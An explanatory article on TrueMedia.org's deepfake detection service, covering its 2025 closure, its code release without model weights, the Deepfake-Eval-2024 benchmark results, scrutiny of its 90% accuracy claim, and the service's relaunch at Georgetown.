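Fakes of unclear origin were still circulating in 2026, the year of the US midterms. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) describes AI-made photographs of Representative Ilhan Omar posing with a man who had sprayed her with vinegar at a public meeting. They flooded X and Facebook after Trump falsely suggested that she had staged the attack. Much like the smiling agents of 2024, these were fake pictures attached to an existing rumour, which is far from a concerted attack on an election.

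### Why the service closed

TrueMedia.org told its users on 7 January 2025 that it was closing the service. They could log in and download a record of their analyses until 13 January, after which the organisation would close all accounts and data.

Etzioni said the high cost of running the service had played a part in the closure. The $464,977 that TrueMedia.org had left at the end of 2024 would have lasted about two months at that year's rate of spending. The group considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but Etzioni told GeekWire that this did not fit its charter. He had conceived it as a project for 2024, and the end of the election year "just seemed to be a natural ending point". He also planned to return to business, saying it was too exciting a time not to be doing an AI startup.

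A company might not have found many customers anyway. Kim recalls a pilot with a leading social media company, which budgeted surprisingly little for it. She had previously worked at Scale AI, a supplier of training data, where customers in fields such as self-driving cars had spent heavily. She thought the platforms were ambivalent because deepfakes often keep users engaged, and because corrections written by users, such as the notes on X, were free and fairly reliable. She considered personal scams a more serious threat, such as a fake emergency call asking for money, because there is no crowd to check the story.

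Kim came to think that marking content when it is made would be cheaper than detecting fakes after they spread. This is close to the labelling that Etzioni proposed in 2018 and has the same weakness.

### The code release and the missing weights

On 27 January, TrueMedia.org published the code for its in-house models, its web application and its bot on X. *Open source release* (2025) announced that the code was under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, even in a commercial product. The organisation said it wanted to improve the whole detection industry. The video model GenConViT had a separate licence.

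The release left out the model weights, the learned numbers that the published detectors need to work. In a notice dated 3 February 2025 in the *ML Models Collection*, TrueMedia.org said it had not shared the weights with anyone and was still working on a policy to prevent misuse. Researchers could apply by email, giving their affiliation, purpose and a project outline, and agreeing to ethical guidelines. A copy of the page from January 2026 carried the same notice, so the weights had apparently not become public in the year after the release. It is unclear whether any applicant received them privately.

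Forgers had been able to test their drafts on the public site, but the weights would have let them do so in private and without limit. Withholding the weights, however, also kept the detectors from the newsrooms and researchers the release was supposed to help. Anyone reviving the service from the code would have had to retrain the in-house models and make their own arrangements with the commercial companies, whose detectors TrueMedia.org had no right to release.

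## How accurate the detectors were, and the relaunch at Georgetown

Outsiders did not have the weights for TrueMedia.org's in-house models, so they could not run the models to check its advertised accuracy. They have only a few figures from the team and the test set it published in March 2025.

### The claim of 90% accuracy

In 2024, the accuracy figure usually given for TrueMedia's detectors was about 90%. Etzioni gave it in interviews, and the October review *TrueMedia.org is the easiest way to spot deepfakes in 2024* repeated it. The organisation's GitHub page, *Identifying Political Deepfakes in Social Media using AI*, later gave "over 90% accuracy" for the in-house models and outside detectors combined.

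Kim reports accuracy above 90%, precision of about 92% and recall of around 75% on user-uploaded videos that the team had not used for training. The service therefore missed about one fake video in four, so anyone who took Etzioni's 90% to mean the share of fakes it caught would have expected too much.

The table below applies Kim's figures to two invented batches of 1,000 videos. The detector has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of about 3% in both.

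| | 300 fakes in 1,000 | 10 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 225 | 7.5 |
| Fakes missed | 75 | 2.5 |
| Real videos flagged as fake | 20 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 96.9% |
| Precision | 92% | 21% |

In the batch with few fakes, only about one flag in five is right, although accuracy is higher.

The first batch is probably close to what Kim's team had, because her three figures can all be true only if fewer than about a third of the videos were fake. For every 100 fakes, a recall of 75% means 25 were missed, and a precision of 92% means six or seven real videos were wrongly flagged. Those nearly 32 mistakes are less than 10% of the total only if there were more than 315 videos.

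The second batch may now be too pessimistic. In October 2026, Hany Farid, the Berkeley expert on manipulated media, estimated that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Farid's estimate is hard to check, but if half of all videos were deepfakes, 96% of this detector's flags would be right.

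### The Deepfake-Eval-2024 test set

TrueMedia.org refused to share its collection of deepfakes while the service was running. It explained in its *FAQ* that bad actors might get hold of the files, and that other developers might train their detectors on them, so the team could no longer use the collection to test those detectors. The concern about training mattered less once the service had closed. On 4 March 2025 the team released Deepfake-Eval-2024, which Chandra and colleagues describe in their paper of the same name.

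Access to the dataset is still restricted to applicants who can show that they belong to a research institution or work on deepfake detection. In May 2027 the team plans to admit anyone who accepts the terms, because it expects generators to have advanced so much by then that the files will be of little use to forgers. If generators do advance that far, the dataset will also be a poor test of detectors.

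The set contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. It comes from 88 websites and is in 52 languages, though almost 79% is in English. Users of the service, mainly journalists, supplied much of the material, and the team added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. Researchers who built earlier collections of deepfakes in circulation had searched for posts labelled as deepfakes, which misses the ones people are trying to pass off as genuine.

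The team kept only images and videos with realistic faces. This removed cartoons and art, but also scenes without people. It presumably excluded two fakes on TrueMedia.org's own list, one of a missile attack on a Lebanese airport and one of a flooded Disney World.

Three experienced labellers and four research interns labelled the items. They looked for the original source or a professional fact-check, and for signs of AI such as merged fingers, waxy skin or lips only roughly in sync with the sound. If they found no source, an image needed at least three such signs to count as fake. A dubbed video with an unaltered picture counted as real, and so did a genuine picture in a misleading context. The labellers left out anything they could not settle.

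Audio was harder to label because a skilled impersonator can sound just like a cloned voice. When no source settled the question, the labellers called a recording fake only if something about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial detectors rated it more than 80% likely to be fake. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this ties the audio labels to existing detectors. It probably makes the audio test too easy, since a fake that fooled those detectors was less likely to be included as a fake.

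To check the labels, the team's lead reviewed a random tenth of the items and disagreed with the first labeller on 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. Most of these disagreements were over whether to call an item "unknown". One person chose "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio and none of the images. Chandra and colleagues infer that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy on the set. That standard is a little strict, because the detectors had only the file, while the labellers could also search the web. The check would also miss any mistake that both people made.

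### How single detectors scored

Chandra and colleagues tested nine open-source detectors, three for each type of media, as their developers had released them. They then fine-tuned each one on 60% of the set and tested it on the other 40%. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Media | Detector | On its developers' test data | On Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After fine-tuning |
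|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UniversalFakeDetect | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 or 0.55 |

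Before fine-tuning, most of the nine detectors did little better than guessing. TrueMedia.org had adapted five of them for its service (all three video models, UniversalFakeDetect and DistilDIRE), but the versions in the table are not the ones it ran.

Fine-tuning helped the audio models most and did little for the image models. UniversalFakeDetect ended up with 63% accuracy by labelling every image fake in a test where 63% of the images were fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 image detectors on 100 difficult images, used a measure that exposes this failing, the Matthews correlation coefficient. By convention, it is zero for a detector that gives every item the same label.

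The paper gives two different accuracies for NPR after fine-tuning. The main text gives 69%, the highest of the open-source image models, but the supplement gives 58%. If the supplement is right, none of the three image models was more accurate than a program that labels everything fake.

The latest version of the paper also makes three statements about video that don't match its table. Chandra and colleagues state that the AUC of the video models fell by 50% on average, but the table implies about 41%. They put the average gain from fine-tuning at 57.6%, but the table implies about 27%. They give 0.58 as the highest AUC of any unmodified open-source model, but GenConViT has 0.63. All three statements would be correct if GenConViT had scored 0.37, which is what 0.63 becomes if the real and fake labels are swapped. The team probably corrected the table but not the text. The stated falls of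 48% for audio and 45% for images match the table.

The commercial models did better. The team tested all 22 on part of the dataset and the best three for each type of media on all of it. It did not name the models because its contracts did not allow it to. The best video model was right 78% of the time and the best audio model 89%. For images, the best accuracy is 82% in the main text and 86% in the supplement. These figures are for different models, and the one with 82% accuracy has the higher AUC.

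None of the detectors reached 90% accuracy. The three best image models rarely raised false alarms (97% to 99% precision), but they missed 21% to 36% of the fakes. For video, accuracy dropped to 66% for the second-best model and 59% for the third. An ensemble that weighted the three best video models equally could easily have done worse than the best one alone.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies owe their lead mostly to better training data, because fine-tuning brought GenConViT to 75% accuracy and P3 to 86%, close to the best commercial models. All these scores are slightly too high because the team left out of each detector's score any files it failed to process.

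### Where the detectors went wrong

Some of the errors came from a lack of recent examples. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion generators such as OpenAI's Sora than on other videos. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to about 5%.

Other errors were harder to reduce. On videos that mixed real and fake faces, the gap shrank only from 31% to 17%. On videos where the forger had altered something other than a face, it grew from 17% to 35%, probably because the models had improved on everything else.

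Besides having trouble with music and foreign languages, the fine-tuned audio models were about 35% less accurate on silent clips and 8% less accurate on clips with background noise. Text over a picture made the fine-tuned image models 9% less accurate. Still, many of the errors had no cause that a person could see or hear. About a third of the audio errors involved background music, and only 5% of the image errors involved text.

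### What the test means for the 90% claim

Chandra and colleagues published no score for TrueMedia.org's ensemble, so their test cannot refute the 90% claim. An ensemble can be more accurate than its best detector if the detectors make different mistakes. The service also checked for fake voices and fake faces in the same video, while Chandra and colleagues scored sound and picture separately. Human analysts sometimes corrected the service's results as well.

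The set is also deliberately hard, since people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. This is a weaker defence than it seems, because Kim's figures also come from videos that users submitted.

The share of fakes, 47% of the 2,036 videos in the set, accounts for part of the difference. At that share, a detector with Kim's recall and a false positive rate of 3% would be right about 87% of the time, which is below the advertised 90% but nine points above the best commercial video model. The ensemble may have been that good. TrueMedia.org had the labelled videos and the system it needed to show this, but it does not seem to have published the comparison. The claim is unproven and looks optimistic for video.

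### Later results

By 2026 the best scores on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had risen a little. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a system from their own company, BitMind. It reached an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the commercial models reported in the main text of the 2025 paper.

BitMind builds its detectors from the results of an ongoing competition that pays some participants to generate new fakes and others to detect them. Miyachi and Uys argue that a detector starts to become outdated as soon as its training ends. They compared successive versions of their system on fakes from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. If they are right, TrueMedia.org's published models would need retraining on recent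 fakes even if someone had the weights.

BitMind's detector is less useful than its video AUC of 0.822 suggests. Miyachi and Uys themselves report that when it flags only 1% of the real videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, it catches just 24% of the fake ones. Kim's figures imply that TrueMedia.org's 2024 ensemble caught 75% of fake videos while flagging about 3% of real ones. Those rates would give an AUC of 0.86 even for a detector that answered only yes or no (the average of 75% of fakes caught and 97% of real videos left alone). The ensemble would then have done better on video than a specialised product did two years later. The two were tested on different videos, and BitMind's score covers only the picture, but the comparison is one more reason to doubt Kim's figures.

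Independent researchers have questioned the tests as well as the detectors. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) audits the test sets and warns against treating a high score as forensic skill before checking how much of the test can be solved with general-purpose image features. UniversalFakeDetect, which relies on such features, illustrates the risk because it did well on its developers' test data but badly on media that people had actually shared.

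In July 2026, Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade detection tools he had created, according to KASU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

### The relaunch at Georgetown

Video, where commercial detectors scored worst, is missing so far from the version of TrueMedia that Georgetown University runs.

Sources differ on when Georgetown took over TrueMedia.org. GeekWire covered the announcement in 2025 and expected the service back online "later this year". The Georgetown team at TrueMedia writes that the university stepped in during December 2025, "as the original nonprofit prepared to sunset". Georgetown most likely announced its plan first and completed the handover in December.

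The relaunch took longer than planned. TrueMedia's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which is in Georgetown's name, was last updated on 22 June 2026. At the start of December 2026, the site still invited visitors to request access to a closed beta, a trial version for selected users. The general public apparently could not use the tool during the US midterm elections that November.

Lisa Singh, a professor of computer science and public policy, directs the project. Sejin Paik, formerly TrueMedia.org's product manager and a co-author of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 paper, leads product and applied research. Renée DiResta, one of the original advisers, now works at Georgetown and leads the project's research on manipulation and policy. Yoshi Kohno leads its work on security and privacy. When the McCourt School of Public Policy announced the move in *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School*,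 it also named Michelle De Mooy to oversee the project with Singh, and Julie Kanzler Dang to lead the technical work. Etzioni became an informal adviser. The team thanks Camp.org for its "ongoing support" but does not give an amount.

Users can check whether an image or recording is AI-made by uploading it or pasting a link to a post. TrueMedia's *Tools* lists video as "to come", without a reason or a date. Users can also paste in text to check whether it is true, a kind of fact-checking the original group didn't do. This could help with genuine clips that carry false captions, but the user would have to check the caption separately and then judge whether it fits the clip.

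As before, the tool combines several detectors. According to *How it works*, users see the combined score, each detector's result, the level of uncertainty and notes from the project's forensics staff. The team also promises to publish accuracy figures and known weaknesses, and says that no detector is right every time.

The biggest change is that a person now checks every decision a model makes. This should catch some of the errors that detectors make on compressed or edited files, though people cannot always tell either; Deepfake-Eval-2024 left out items marked "unknown". Checking also takes time. At five minutes each, the 60,000 items the original service analysed would have required 5,000 hours, or more than three people working full-time for the nine months it was open. Georgetown has volunteer labellers, but the workload may be one reason for keeping the beta closed. Reporters on deadline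 may also have to wait longer than the minute or two Etzioni promised them.
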